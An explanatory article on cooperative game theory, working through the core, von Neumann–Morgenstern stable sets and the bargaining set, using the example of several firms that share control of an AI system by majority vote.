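# Stable sets, bargaining sets and the kernel: dividing control of a shared AI when the core is empty

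## Why can a majority vote over a shared AI leave no stable division?

Cooperative game theory studies what groups of players can secure by acting together and how the members of a group might share it. Non-cooperative game theory, the better-known branch, follows each player's moves, whereas cooperative theorists record only how much each possible group could obtain and ask which ways of sharing it would last. The answers are called solution concepts, and researchers use them in two ways. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026), which translates between the vocabularies of game theory and machine learning, treats them as normative accounts of how players ought to divide a surplus. Experimenters such as Funaki, Sol and Willinger (2021), in *Equal division among the few*, treat them as forecasts and check them against what people do.

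The usual test of stability is the core, which Cornet and Pintér (2026), in *On the Nonemptiness of the Core*, credit to Shapley in 1955 and Gillies in 1959. A division is in the core if no group of players could make all its members better off by acting without the rest. Many economic games have such divisions. Manea (2017), in *Cooperative Games*, proves, for instance, that every competitive equilibrium of a simple exchange economy lies in its core. Majority voting over a fixed prize is the standard case in which no such division exists. This matters for AI because several firms or states may come to share a powerful AI system and decide by vote who commands it. If any majority can take command, then for any division of the benefits, some majority can find another division that all its members prefer.

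### Three holders and one prize

Suppose three firms, A, B and C, jointly hold an AI that carries out any instruction at least two of them sign. We call the firms the holders and the benefit of commanding the AI the prize. Only proportions matter, so we set the prize at 1.

The characteristic function, written v, gives the total that each coalition can secure by itself, where a coalition is any group of holders, including a group of one. Writing AB for the coalition of A and B, the values are:

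- v(A) = v(B) = v(C) = 0
- v(AB) = v(AC) = v(BC) = 1
- v(ABC) = 1

Any two of the three firms can control the AI, but no firm can do so alone, and a pair gains nothing by adding the third. Manea calls this the three-player majority game. It is also a simple game, which *Simple Games* (Shapley, 1954) defines as one in which each coalition "either wins outright or is completely impotent"; a winning coalition is worth 1 and a losing one 0. A winning coalition is minimal if it would lose whenever any one member left. Here the three pairs are minimal. The coalition of all three also wins, but it is not minimal because it would still win if any one firm left.

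The members of a coalition can share its winnings however they choose. The theory assumes transferable utility, which *The Nucleolus, the Kernel, and the Bargaining Set* (Iñarra, Serrano and Shimomura, 2019) describes as the existence of some good, such as money, that players can pass to one another at a one-to-one rate. A division is a list of three numbers (p, q, r), the shares of A, B and C. An imputation is a division that hands out the whole prize and gives each holder at least what that holder could get alone. In this game, that means p, q and r add up to 1 and none is negative. Equal thirds are an imputation, and so is (1, 0, 0).

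A coalition structure is the partition of the holders into the coalitions that have formed. Three holders have five possible structures: all together, all apart, or one of three pairs with the remaining holder alone. If A and B form a pair, they share v(AB) = 1 and C gets v(C) = 0. In the majority game, a pair has as much to divide as all three holders together, so every division a pair could agree on is also an imputation. This is no longer true if the third holder adds to the total.

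One division dominates another if some coalition can secure its share of the first and every member of that coalition gets strictly more from the first than from the second. For example, (1/2, 1/2, 0) dominates (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) through the coalition AB, because A and B can control the AI together and each get 1/2 instead of 1/3. C loses, but A and B don't need C's consent. In this game, one division can dominate another only through a pair, because a single holder can secure nothing alone and all three cannot gain at once from a prize of constant size.

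### Proof that the core is empty

The core is the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on for all its members. If the members of a coalition S together receive less than v(S), the amount they can secure by themselves, they can take v(S) instead and share the difference among themselves so that each gains. If they already receive v(S) or more, they cannot all gain. A division is therefore in the core exactly when every coalition S receives at least v(S).

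For the majority game the test puts three conditions on the shares, one for each pair:

- p + q ≥ 1
- p + r ≥ 1
- q + r ≥ 1

Adding the three inequalities gives 2(p + q + r) ≥ 3, because each share appears twice. But the holders are dividing a single prize, so p + q + r = 1, and the inequality becomes 2 ≥ 3, which is false. No division satisfies all three inequalities, so the core is empty.

No division is close to stable, because some pair can always gain at least a third of the prize by taking command. Each holder belongs to two of the three pairs, so the pairs' shares always add up to twice the prize, and at least one pair receives two-thirds of it or less. Equal thirds make the largest such gain as small as possible.

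A and B start by splitting control evenly. C, who has nothing, offers B more than half. That leaves A with nothing, so A has a reason to approach C, and a deal between them would leave B out.

| Stage | Who is in command | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C wins over B | B and C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A wins over C | A and C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B wins over A | A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

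At each change, both members of the new pair gain. First B moves from 0.5 to 0.6 and C from 0 to 0.4. Then C moves up to 0.6 and A from 0 to 0.4. Then A moves up to 0.5 and B from 0 to 0.5, which returns the holders to the division they started with. Domination can therefore run in a circle, unlike a relation such as "taller than". One division can dominate a second, the second a third, and the third the first, so a search for the best division by successive improvements may never end.

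### When the third holder adds something

Real partners usually contribute more than a vote. One firm may supply computing power, another the data and a third the engineers, and an AI that two of them run without the third may be worth less. Suppose a pair can secure only a, a number between 0 and 1, while all three together still secure 1. The core then requires each pair to receive at least a. Adding the three pair conditions gives 2 ≥ 3a, so the core is empty if a is greater than 2/3. If a is 2/3 or less, the core contains the equal split, which gives each holder 1/3 and each pair 2/3.

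A stable division of the AI exists if losing any one holder would destroy at least a third of its value. At a = 2/3, the core contains only the division into equal thirds. The core widens as a falls, because each pair must receive at least a, which leaves the remaining holder at most 1 − a. At a = 1/2, the core contains every division that gives nobody more than half.

The experiment by Funaki and colleagues falls on the unstable side of this line. A pair of participants could share 260 points and all three could share 300, so a was about 0.87, and satisfying every pair would have taken 390 points. *Cooperative Integer Programming Games* (2026) contains an example in which a pair is worth 10 and all three players are worth 12, but satisfying every pair would take 15. The coalition structure now matters, because if the three players split into a pair and a single, they earn 10 instead of 12,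 a loss of nearly 17 per cent. The split is not stable by itself either. If the pair divides its 10 equally, the player left out can offer one member 6 instead of 5 and keep 4.

Adding up the pair conditions is a special case of a general method, the Bondareva–Shapley theorem of the 1960s, which Manea explains in terms of time. Each player has one unit of time to divide among the coalitions that include them. A coalition earns its worth in proportion to the time that all its members are active in it. The core is non-empty if and only if no such timetable earns more than all the players would earn by working together the whole time. In the three-holder game, if each pair is active for half the time, every holder is fully occupied and the pairs earn 3a/2 in total, which exceeds 1 when a is greater than 2/3. In the pure majority case, where a = 1, they earn 1.5.

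### Veto players

For simple games, the general condition reduces to whether there is a veto player, meaning a player who belongs to every winning coalition. *The Core*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives an equivalent definition that is easy to check. A player is a veto player if all the other players together lose without them.

A simple game with a transferable prize has a non-empty core if and only if it has a veto player. *Solving Cooperative Reliability Games* (2012) calls this a folklore theorem, a result that specialists know but whose first author is not settled.

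Suppose a division is in the core, and consider any holder without a veto. Some winning coalition excludes this holder. Its members must together receive the whole prize, since otherwise they could take it for themselves. Shares cannot be negative, so the excluded holder gets zero. If no holder has a veto, every holder gets zero. But the shares must add up to 1, so the core is empty.

Conversely, suppose there are veto players and they divide the whole prize among themselves in any way they like. Every winning coalition contains all of them, so it already receives 1 and has nothing to gain, and the division is therefore in the core.

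By the same argument, a non-empty core contains exactly the divisions that give everything to the veto players. In an example from Jackson and colleagues, four parties share $100 million, and the core is empty under the original voting rule. When the rule changes to require an 80 per cent majority, the minimal winning coalitions become ABC and ABD, so A and B acquire vetoes and the core consists of every way of splitting the money between them.

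If the three firms rewrite their agreement so that an instruction needs A's signature and one other, the core has a single member, (1, 0, 0), which gives A everything. Suppose B were receiving 0.1 and C nothing. A could drop B and sign with C for 0.05, and both A and C would be better off. B and C can keep undercutting each other in this way until both get nothing. If the agreement requires all three signatures, every firm has a veto and every imputation is in the core, from equal thirds to (1, 0, 0). Giving at least one firm a veto therefore makes a stable division possible, but the firms with vetoes then get the whole prize, and if all three have one, the core leaves the division completely open.

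### An unequal example: the apex game

Joint holders are seldom exact equals. The smallest well-studied game with one large player and several small ones is the apex game, in which A has two votes, B, C and D have one vote each, and three votes win. Montero (1999), in *Noncooperative Bargaining in Apex Games and the Kernel*, defines it for any number of small players from three upwards: with n players in all, the large one has n − 2 votes, the others have one each, and n − 1 votes win. The four-player version has four minimal winning coalitions:

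- A and B
- A and C
- A and D
- B, C and D

Equal votes can produce the same game. In *Simple Games*, Airiau gets the same winning coalitions from four equal voters who decide by majority, with the first voter's choice settling any tie. A consortium of four firms with equal votes, one of which breaks ties as chair, is therefore playing the apex game.

The core is empty because no holder has a veto. B, C and D can win without A, and A can win with any two of the small holders if the third leaves. For a division to be in the core, each of the three pairs containing A must receive at least 1, and so must B, C and D together. Adding the three pair conditions to twice the condition for B, C and D counts every share three times and gives a total of at least 5. The shares must therefore add up to at least 5/3, but the prize is only 1. A prize of 5/3 would be just enough to satisfy every winning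 coalition, with 2/3 going to A and 1/3 to each of the others.

Montero compares the importance of apex games to that of the prisoner's dilemma, the standard two-player example of individual interest defeating joint interest. The small holders' position explains the comparison. A needs only one of them, so it can make them compete. Each small holder can join the other two, at the risk that one of them accepts a good offer from A, or can compete with them for A's favour. Both choices occur in this cycle. B, C and D start with 1/3 each. A offers B 0.4 and keeps 0.6. C, now with nothing, undercuts B by accepting 0.3, which leaves A with 0.7. B and D, now with nothing, propose equal thirds to C again, and C accepts because 1/3 is more than 0.3.

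### Assumptions about the AI

The arithmetic applies to a real AI only as far as three assumptions hold.

The majority game assumes that control is all or nothing, so whoever commands the AI gets the entire benefit and those outside get none. Much of the support for this assumption comes from arguments about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first project to build it might quickly automate nearly the whole economy, disarm every rival military power and stop others from building their own, though it presents these possibilities as speculative. The assumption looks too strong for less capable AI, since a firm outside the ruling majority may still benefit from a licence or its own copy. But guaranteeing everyone a minimum does not remove the instability. In one version of their experiment, Funaki and colleagues gave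 every participant 100 points whatever happened, and raised the totals for pairs and for all three to match. Subtracting those points gives back the original game, with its empty core. The same subtraction works when exclusion harms a holder, provided the harm is the same whichever coalition rules. If one majority would treat the outsider much worse than another would, the characteristic function doesn't capture the difference, because it doesn't include what a coalition does to those outside it.

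The holders must also be able to divide the benefits. Revenue is easy to divide, and computing time fairly easy. Holders who must choose a single objective for the AI face a different problem, because they can't divide the objective and have no obvious way to compensate the losers.

Finally, the members of a coalition have to keep to an agreement for as long as it lasts. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* treats v(S) as a binding agreement about what the coalition S can guarantee.

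The assumption that pacts are binding is delicate in a majority game. B will leave A for C only if B can rely on C's promise of 0.6, so a pact must bind its members to the shares they agreed. Yet the cycle of offers also requires that two holders can end a pact whenever they both prefer another. If the first pair to sign could permanently exclude the third holder, the bargaining would stop there. The theory does not specify who speaks first, how long a pact runs or when talks close. Funaki and colleagues count this as both a merit and a fault, because the results do not depend on the details of a procedure but players also have no last step from which to reason backwards.

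People in such games do reach agreements. In that experiment, the groups of three settled in all but one of 720 rounds, although the first accepted offer ended the round, so nobody had the chance to break a deal. An empty core can't help predict which division they will choose, because it rules out every one, including equal thirds, an even split between two holders and a grab by one holder. Stable sets, the bargaining set and the kernel try to make prediction possible by requiring a weaker kind of stability that some divisions can meet.

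## What do von Neumann and Morgenstern's stable sets predict?

A division fails the core's test as soon as some coalition can improve on it, even if another coalition would overturn the improvement a day later. The founders of cooperative game theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), used a weaker test, which judges a whole set of divisions at once. They called a set that passes a "solution", and later writers call it a stable set. It has to meet two conditions:

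- Internal stability: no division in the set dominates another division in the set.
- External stability: for every division outside the set, some division in the set dominates it.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern read a stable set as a "standard of behavior", a convention about which divisions are acceptable. Ray and Vohra (2013), in *The Farsighted Stable Set*, spell out why such a standard would last. Once the players accept it, no coalition can use one acceptable division to overturn another, and any unacceptable division gives some coalition a reason to return to an acceptable one. A division outside the set may still dominate one inside it, but the gain would not last, because something inside the set dominates the newcomer in turn. (Domination compares a division only with its immediate replacement, a short-sightedness that the economist John Harsanyi criticised in 1974.)

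The definition is circular, as Ray and Vohra note, because whether a division belongs to a stable set depends on which others belong. By contrast, one can check whether a division is in the core without knowing which others are. In practice, one finds a stable set by proposing a set and then checking both conditions.

### Three half-and-half splits

For the three firms that share an AI, the symmetric stable set has three members: (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (0, 1/2, 1/2).

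The set is internally stable because each move within it benefits only one holder, and one holder can't command the AI alone. For example, moving from (1/2, 1/2, 0) to (1/2, 0, 1/2) benefits only C, since A's share stays the same and B's falls.

The set is externally stable because any division outside it gives at least two holders less than 1/2. Otherwise, two holders would have at least 1/2 each. Since the shares add up to 1, they would have exactly 1/2 each and the third would have nothing, so the division would be in the set. The two holders with less than 1/2 can take command and split the prize evenly, which makes both better off and is a division in the set.

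Under this standard, B should be wary of C's offer of 0.6, which started the cycle in the majority game. If B accepts, the division is (0, 0.6, 0.4), and A and C both have less than half. They can replace it with an even split between themselves, which leaves B with nothing. *Fair Stable Sets of Simple Games* (Talamàs, 2017) gives the intuition for governments, where a ruling coalition of two parties is vulnerable when one receives less than the other.

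Talamàs calls a stable set fair if swapping players with identical roles leaves the set unchanged. The three half-and-half splits form the only fair stable set of the majority game. A fair set must contain every rearrangement of each of its members. Suppose it contained a division with three different shares, such as (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). It would also contain (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), which B and C both prefer, and that violates internal stability. Every member must therefore give two holders the same share s and the third holder the remainder, 1 − 2s. All members must have the same s, because otherwise the two equal holders would both prefer the division with the larger s.

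It remains to show that s is 1/2. If s were smaller, (1/2, 1/2, 0) would lie outside the set, so some member would have to dominate it, which requires giving A or B more than 1/2. Only the odd share, 1 − 2s, can be that large, and only if s is below 1/4. But then each member gives only one holder more than 1/3, so no member dominates equal thirds, which also lies outside the set.

### Sets that fix one holder's share

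Suppose instead that everyone accepts that C receives a tenth of the prize, perhaps as a royalty for supplying data, and that A and B may divide the rest however they like. Say A has 0.9 and B has nothing. B could offer C an even split, (0, 0.5, 0.5). But A and B could then both gain by returning C to 0.1 and dividing the remaining 0.9 as 0.2 for A and 0.7 for B. A and B also cannot gain for long by cutting C out, because if they split the prize evenly, C can offer A 0.9 and get the 0.1 back.

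The general version fixes C's share at c and includes every division (p, q, c) in which p and q are nonnegative and add up to 1 − c. Internal stability holds for any c because, in a move within the set, C's share stays the same and whatever A gains B loses, so at most one holder can gain.

For external stability, take a division (p, q, r) in which r differs from c.

If r is greater than c, A and B can reduce C's share to c and split the difference equally. Both gain, and the resulting division is in the set. This step also works for any c.

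If r is less than c, C gains from every division in the set and needs only one partner who also gains. The set gives A at most 1 − c, when B gets nothing, so A will join C if p is less than 1 − c. Likewise, B will join C if q is less than 1 − c. C fails to find a partner only if p and q are both at least 1 − c, which would make p + q at least 2 − 2c. If c is below 1/2, C always finds a partner, because 2 − 2c is greater than 1 and p + q can't exceed 1.

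The proof fails at c = 1/2 because the division (1/2, 1/2, 0) lies outside the set and C can offer A or B at most 1/2, which each already has. The same division rules out any larger c, so the set is stable exactly when 0 ≤ c < 1/2. Owen (1966) proves a general condition for such sets in *Discriminatory Solutions of n-Person Games*. For positive c, it requires that the amount A and C can secure together plus the amount B and C can secure together exceed 1 + 2c. In the majority game each pair can secure 1, so the condition again gives c < 1/2.

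These are the discriminatory stable sets. Owen applies the term to any player who always receives the same amount, even one who isn't at a disadvantage. For example, C's fixed share can be 0.45, which leaves A and B an average of 0.275 each. If C's share is 0, the set describes a lasting alliance of A and B against C.

Under the symmetric set, any two holders may command the AI as equals and exclude the third. A discriminatory set instead fixes which holder is set apart and what share that holder gets, but it allows A and B any split of the remainder, even one that gives A all of it. Weber (1982), in *Distributive solutions for absolutely stable games*, suggests that this distributive side of such sets is conceptually as important as the discrimination. In the example with the royalty, the convention fixes a tenth of the prize and leaves open how A and B will divide the other nine-tenths.

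### When a pair is worth less than all three

When a pair's worth a is between 2/3 and 1, the core is still empty, and Muto's *Stable Sets for Symmetric, n-Person Cooperative Games* (1978) gives the symmetric stable set. It contains every division in which some two holders receive equal shares of at least 1 − a and the third receives at most 1 − a.

In this stable set, two holders share equally and the third gets anything from nothing to 1 − a, the amount the third adds to a pair. In the experiment by Funaki and colleagues, where a pair gets 260 points and all three together get 300, the set runs from (130, 130, 40) to (150, 150, 0), and includes the same splits with the holders in different positions. As a approaches 1, the third holder's possible share shrinks to zero and only the three half-and-half splits remain.

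The pair's equal split has to hold up when one partner tries to take more. Suppose A has 145 points, B has 135 and C has 20. B and C can move to (138, 138, 24), which is in the set. Both gain and A loses, and their combined 162 points are less than the 260 they could secure together without A. If instead two holders each have fewer than 130, they can claim 130 each.

The range of shares c that a discriminatory set can assign to C narrows as a falls. A and B can push C back down to c only if they can secure 1 − c by themselves, so c must be at least 1 − a. It must also be less than a − 1/2 (Owen's condition), so that C can find a partner whenever A and B try to take more. In the 300-point experiment, a convention could therefore fix one participant's payoff anywhere from 40 points up to, but not including, 110. A convention could not fix the payoff at zero, because the other two can't secure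 all 300 points by themselves. When a is 3/4 or less, no value of c meets both requirements. But Muto shows that when a is between 2/3 and 3/4, a set that fixes one share at 1 − a becomes stable once some further divisions are added.

Below that range, the stable sets get closer to the core. Every stable set contains the core, because no division dominates one in the core. Muto showed that when a is 1/2 or less, the core is itself a stable set, so the two theories agree.

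Requiring more signatures also changes the prediction. Suppose four firms hold the AI and any three can command it. No firm has a veto, so the core is empty. In Muto's symmetric stable set for this game, two firms each receive a share s and the other two each receive a share t, where s and t add up to 1/2. In any other division, the second-largest and smallest shares add up to less than 1/2, so the three firms other than the one with the largest share can all get more from some division in the set. The set includes equal quarters and (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0). By contrast, when three firms hold the AI and any two can command it, the symmetric set excludes equal division.

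### Unequal votes and main simple solutions

The half-and-half argument extends to the apex game, where A has two of the five votes, B, C and D have one each, and three votes win, if we can assign each holder a demand so that the demands in every minimal winning coalition add up to exactly 1. A can win with any one of the small holders, so the small holders must all have the same demand. B, C and D can also win together, so each of them demands 1/3, which leaves 2/3 for A.

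The proposed stable set pays every member of one minimal winning coalition its price and everyone else nothing:

| Who is in command | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| A and D | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| B, C and D | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Each holder in the table receives either their price or nothing, so moving from one row to another benefits only holders who had nothing in the first row. Those holders were all outside that row's winning coalition. Two coalitions with no members in common can't both win, so the holders who gain can't take control, and the set is internally stable.

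Suppose a division isn't in the table, and consider the holders who receive less than their price. If they can win together, some minimal winning coalition among them can claim its prices, and every member gains. If they can't, the remaining holders can win, because one side or the other always has three votes. The remaining holders each have at least their price, and they include a minimal winning coalition, whose prices add up to 1. That coalition must then hold the whole prize, with each member receiving exactly the price and everyone else nothing. Such a division is in the table, so this second case can't occur.

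A set built from prices in this way is called a main simple solution. The proof uses only the prices and the fact that exactly one of any two opposing camps wins, so it also applies to other games. In the three-firm majority game, every price is 1/2. With five equal holders and majority rule, each price is 1/3, and any three holders may share the prize equally.

The apex game also has many stable sets besides the main simple solution. Fix A's share at any amount below 2/3 and let B, C and D divide the rest in any way. If A takes more than the fixed amount, the three small holders can win together and share the excess. If A receives less, A can take the fixed amount and offer one small holder everything else. This offer fails only if each small holder already has at least that much, which is impossible because the three shares would add up to more than the whole prize. The set is therefore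 stable as long as A's fixed share is below 2/3, just as C's had to be below 1/2 in the majority game. *The Four-Person Constant-Sum Games; Discriminatory Solutions on the Main Diagonal* (Owen, 1970) lists seven types of stable set that give one player a constant amount in four-player games where the other three are alike.

Prices don't yield a stable set when two opposing camps can both lose. For example, if an instruction needs A's signature and one other, A alone loses, and so do B and C together. The core of this game gives A everything. Talamàs works out the fair stable set, which contains every division that gives B and C equal shares, from (1, 0, 0) through equal thirds to (0, 1/2, 1/2). If B had more than C, A and C could both gain by moving to a division that gives A slightly more and splits the rest equally between B and C.

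Starting from equal thirds, A might offer C half the prize to leave B out. C should refuse under this standard, because A could then turn to B, and the return to equal treatment of B and C would leave C with less than 1/4. B and C can in effect act as a cartel against A, the holder with the veto. The core can't represent this. But the standard allows the cartel's total share to be any size.

### Too many standards

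For each holder in the majority game, there is a discriminatory set for every c that is at least 0 and less than 1/2. The game therefore has infinitely many stable sets, and together they rule out no division. In any division, at least one holder receives less than half, so the division belongs to the discriminatory set that fixes that holder's share at that amount. Equal thirds belongs to three discriminatory sets, and (1, 0, 0) belongs to two, one that fixes B at zero and one that fixes C at zero.

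The objection is nearly as old as the theory. In *A Simple Three-Person Poker Game*, Nash and Shapley called the theory "unfortunately weak in its ability to predict the actions of the players". They worked out how three players would bet without cooperating and found that the result lay in exactly two of the game's stable sets, both discriminatory. This fits the count above, because one player's expected gain was well over half of what the three were competing for.

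A defender can reply that groups facing the same opportunities do live by different customs, so a theory of customs should allow more than one. That is a fair description of long-established groups, and the theory can help explain why their arrangements persist. It is less useful for predicting how a new consortium will divide control, because a forecaster would first need to know the convention, and a new consortium has no custom yet.

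Another reply is to require that stable sets be fair in Talamàs's sense. In the majority game, this leaves only the set of three half-and-half splits, though some other games have several fair stable sets. The requirement also assumes something about how the holders treat one another, and equal votes don't ensure that two allied states will treat a rival as they treat each other.

Any single division is compatible with the theory, but a series of bargains can test it. Two divisions can't belong to the same stable set if one dominates the other. If the firms divided the benefits as (0.5, 0.5, 0) one year and (0, 0.6, 0.4) the next, they can't have followed the same stable set in both years, since B and C both prefer the second division. Under the symmetric set, every ruling pair would split the benefits evenly. Under a discriminatory set, one holder's share would stay constant while the other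 two shares varied.

A forecaster would also want a complete list of the stable sets, which is hard to obtain. *Rational expectations and farsighted stability* (Dutta and Vohra, 2017) describes the stable set as "notoriously difficult to work with". Three decades after von Neumann and Morgenstern's book, *An undiscovered von Neumann-Morgenstern solution for the (5,3) majority rule game* (McKelvey and Ordeshook, 1977) reported a new stable set for a game in which five equal voters decide by majority.

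### Games without a stable set

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that every simple game has at least one stable set, as Talamàs notes. For any minimal winning coalition, the divisions that share the whole prize among its members form a stable set. Any division outside this set gives the members less than the whole prize, so they can take command and split the shortfall, and all of them gain. Within the set, the members' total is always the same, so they can't all gain by moving from one division to another, and no smaller group of them can win.

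The stable set that is guaranteed to exist may be one in which A and B share everything and exclude an equally powerful C. According to Talamàs, Rabie found in 1985 that some simple games have no fair stable set.

Outside simple games, a stable set may not exist. The conjecture that every game has one stood for more than twenty years, until Lucas (1968), in *The Proof That a Game May Not Have a Solution*, refuted it with a ten-player game. *Games with No Solutions and Empty Cores* later showed that games with 14 or more players can have both no stable set and an empty core.

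One might try to build such a game from three divisions that dominate one another in a circle, since no subset of a circle of three is stable. When the prize is divisible, other divisions get in the way. Nisan (2021), in *What is a VNM stable set, really?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, explains how Lucas got around this. Leaving aside the players with even numbers, the game has three regions of divisions:

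- In region 1, players 3 and 5 each receive 1, and player 1 receives less than 1.
- In region 3, players 5 and 1 each receive 1, and player 3 receives less than 1.
- In region 5, players 1 and 3 each receive 1, and player 5 receives less than 1.

In all three regions, players 7 and 9 together receive less than 1. The player who is short can join them to move the group to another region, where someone else is short. Player 1 can move the group from region 1 to region 3, player 3 can move it to region 5, and player 5 can move it back to region 1, provided that players 7 and 9 both gain each time. No division outside the regions dominates one inside them.

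Suppose a stable set contained a division x from region 1. Take a division y in region 3 that gives players 7 and 9 more than x does. Since y dominates x, it must be outside the stable set, so some member z in region 5 must dominate y by giving those two players even more. Now take a division w in region 1 that gives players 7 and 9 more than z does. Since w dominates z, it must also be outside the stable set, so some member in region 3 dominates w. That member gives players 7 and 9 more than x does, so it dominates x, which contradicts internal stability.

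The same argument excludes every division in regions 3 and 5. The stable set would then have no members in the three regions, so nothing in it would dominate the divisions there, and external stability would fail. Each step is possible because players 7 and 9 together always have less than 1, which leaves room to give both a little more.

Lucas's example of a game with no stable set matters for the joint holders of an AI only if some coalitions can secure just part of the prize. If every coalition gets either everything or nothing, the game is simple and a stable set is guaranteed to exist. Three equal holders also have a stable set, since Muto gives a symmetric one for every value of a.

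Nisan responds to Lucas's example by interpreting a stable set as the set of divisions that all the players consider plausible outcomes. One plausible division cannot dominate another, because a coalition would move away from the dominated one. Some plausible division must dominate each implausible one, because otherwise nobody would have a reason to leave it. These two rules are equivalent to internal and external stability. The interpretation assumes that all the players share the same beliefs.

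Nisan drops that assumption. Each player has a set of plausible divisions and beliefs about what everyone would think if any given division came up. In Lucas's game, player 1 might accept a shortage in region 1 and not propose region 3, because player 1 expects the others to regard region 3 as implausible. Nisan sketches a proof that consistent beliefs of this kind exist in every zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss.

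Nisan's more general theory ensures that a solution exists, but its predictions are weaker. Nisan concedes that in some games a player can consistently regard any single division as the only plausible one, if the player is allowed to believe that others are badly mistaken. Nisan suggests requiring beliefs to be approximately correct, which would mean adding probabilities, and notes that knowing the players' source code would narrow the outcomes much further, but the proposal includes neither refinement. In a majority game, stable sets already exist and permit every division, so the more general theory can only add possibilities.

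## What does the bargaining set predict?

Forecasting with stable sets requires knowing which convention the holders follow. Aumann and Maschler (1964), in *The Bargaining Set for Cooperative Games*, started from something easier to observe, an argument between two partners about their shares. One partner threatens to leave with other holders for a better deal, and the other tries to show that they could keep their own share without the first. A division is in the bargaining set if the second partner can always answer the threat this way.

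### Objections and counterobjections

The theory applies once the holders have split into coalitions and each coalition has chosen how to divide what it can secure. Let A and B be two partners in the same coalition.

- To object against B, A proposes a coalition that includes A but not B, and a way to share what that coalition can secure. A must get more than now, and the other members at least as much as now.
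- To counterobject, B proposes a coalition that includes B but not A. Every member must get at least as much as now, and anyone whom A had approached must also get at least what A offered.

If B has no counterobjection, A's objection is justified. The bargaining set consists of the divisions at which no partner has a justified objection against another.

Aumann and Maschler defined several versions of the bargaining set. Later writers mostly use the one Davis and Maschler studied in *Existence of Stable Payoff Configurations for Cooperative Games*, which also requires that everyone receive at least what they could get alone.

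The partners don't have to carry out their threats. The lecture notes *The bargaining set* describe an objection as a way for A to demand a payment from B while the coalition stays as it is. Often A and B could not both carry out their threats, because both need the same third holder. The test also assumes that B has time to respond. If A and C could shut B out for good on the day they took command, B's matching offer would come too late.

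### Three equal holders

Suppose any two of three firms can control the AI and share a prize of 1. A and B have formed a pair in which A gets 0.4 and B gets 0.6. A can object by offering C 0.55 and keeping 0.45. To counter, B would have to keep at least 0.6 and give C at least 0.55, which adds up to 1.15. That is more than the prize, so the objection is justified and the division is not in the bargaining set.

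A's objection is justified if A asks for more than 0.4 and less than 0.6. A then offers C more than 0.4, and B can't match that while keeping 0.6. If A asked for 0.65 and offered C 0.35, B could match the offer and still have 0.65.

In general, the two partners are bidding for C. If B's share is q, A's share is 1 − q, and A gains by offering C anything less than q. B can offer C up to 1 − q without losing. A can therefore outbid B if q is greater than 1/2, and likewise B can outbid A if A has more than half. Only the even split, (1/2, 1/2, 0), remains, because each partner must offer C less than 1/2 to gain, and the other can match any such offer.

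If all three firms stay together with shares p, q and r, A can offer C anything less than 1 − p and still gain, while B can offer C up to 1 − q without losing. A can therefore outbid B whenever A has the smaller share. The same holds for every pair of firms, so the bargaining set requires all three shares to be equal. At equal thirds, A must offer C less than 2/3 to gain, and B can match any such offer because it can give C 2/3 and keep 1/3.

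| Coalition structure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B together, C alone | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A and C together, B alone | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| B and C together, A alone | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All three together | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| All three apart | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows how weakly the test constrains the coalition structure. When all three firms are apart, no firm has a partner to object against, so the arrangement passes the test even though the AI benefits no one and any two firms could join to take control of it.

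The bargaining set can't predict which firm will be left out, because the theory takes the coalition structure as given. Lazarova, Borm and colleagues (2006), in *A Bargaining Set Based on External and Internal Stability*, point out that every coalition structure has some division in the bargaining set, so the concept can't explain which coalitions form. Sun, Trockel and Yang, in *Competitive Outcomes and Endogenous Coalition Formation in an n-Person Game*, quote a 1992 survey in which Maschler wrote that nobody had yet satisfactorily explained which coalitions will form, and that existing theory covered the more modest question of how players share the proceeds once coalitions have formed. A forecaster who wants to know whether two allied states will shut out a third needs other evidence, such as their past dealings.

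Shenoy's *On Coalition Formation* works out the bargaining set of every three-player game, including games in which some pairs are worth more than others. Suppose firms A and B can earn 20 together, A and C 30, and B and C 40. If we assign 5 to A, 15 to B and 25 to C, any two of these amounts add up to exactly what that pair can earn, and whichever pair forms, its members receive these amounts. If all three firms together earn 42, that is 3 less than the total of 45, so each receives 1 less, leaving A with 4, B with 14 and C with 24.

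If every pair is worth a, the members of a pair get a/2 each. If all three cooperate, they get 1/3 each when a is greater than 2/3; otherwise, the bargaining set is the core. In the experiment by Funaki and colleagues, where a pair could share 260 points and all three participants 300, the prediction is 130 each for a pair and 100 each for a group of three. Admitting the third participant adds 40 points to the total but leaves each original partner with 30 fewer, so the partners have no reason to do it on those terms.

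### One large holder and three small ones

In the apex game, A has two votes, B, C and D have one each, and three votes win. Suppose A and B share control of the AI, with a share of x for A and 1 − x for B. Each can threaten to form a winning coalition without the other, but A needs only one of C and D to do so, while B needs both.

First suppose A objects by approaching C. A gains by offering C anything less than 1 − x. To counter, B must bring in both C and D. D currently gets nothing, so the definition allows B to bring D in for nothing and offer C up to x. A can outbid B if 1 − x is greater than x, so a division in the bargaining set must give A at least 1/2.

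Now suppose B objects by approaching C and D. B must keep slightly more than 1 − x, which leaves slightly less than x for the other two. A needs only one of them to counter and would choose the one offered less, so B does best to offer them equal shares, just under x/2 each. A can keep x and offer one of them up to 1 − x. A cannot match B's offer if x/2 is greater than 1 − x, that is, if x is greater than 2/3, so A's share can be at most 2/3.

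A therefore gets between 1/2 and 2/3, and B gets between 1/3 and 1/2. For example, if A had 0.75 and B had 0.25, B could keep 0.26 and offer C and D 0.37 each. A could offer either of them at most 0.25 while keeping its 0.75.

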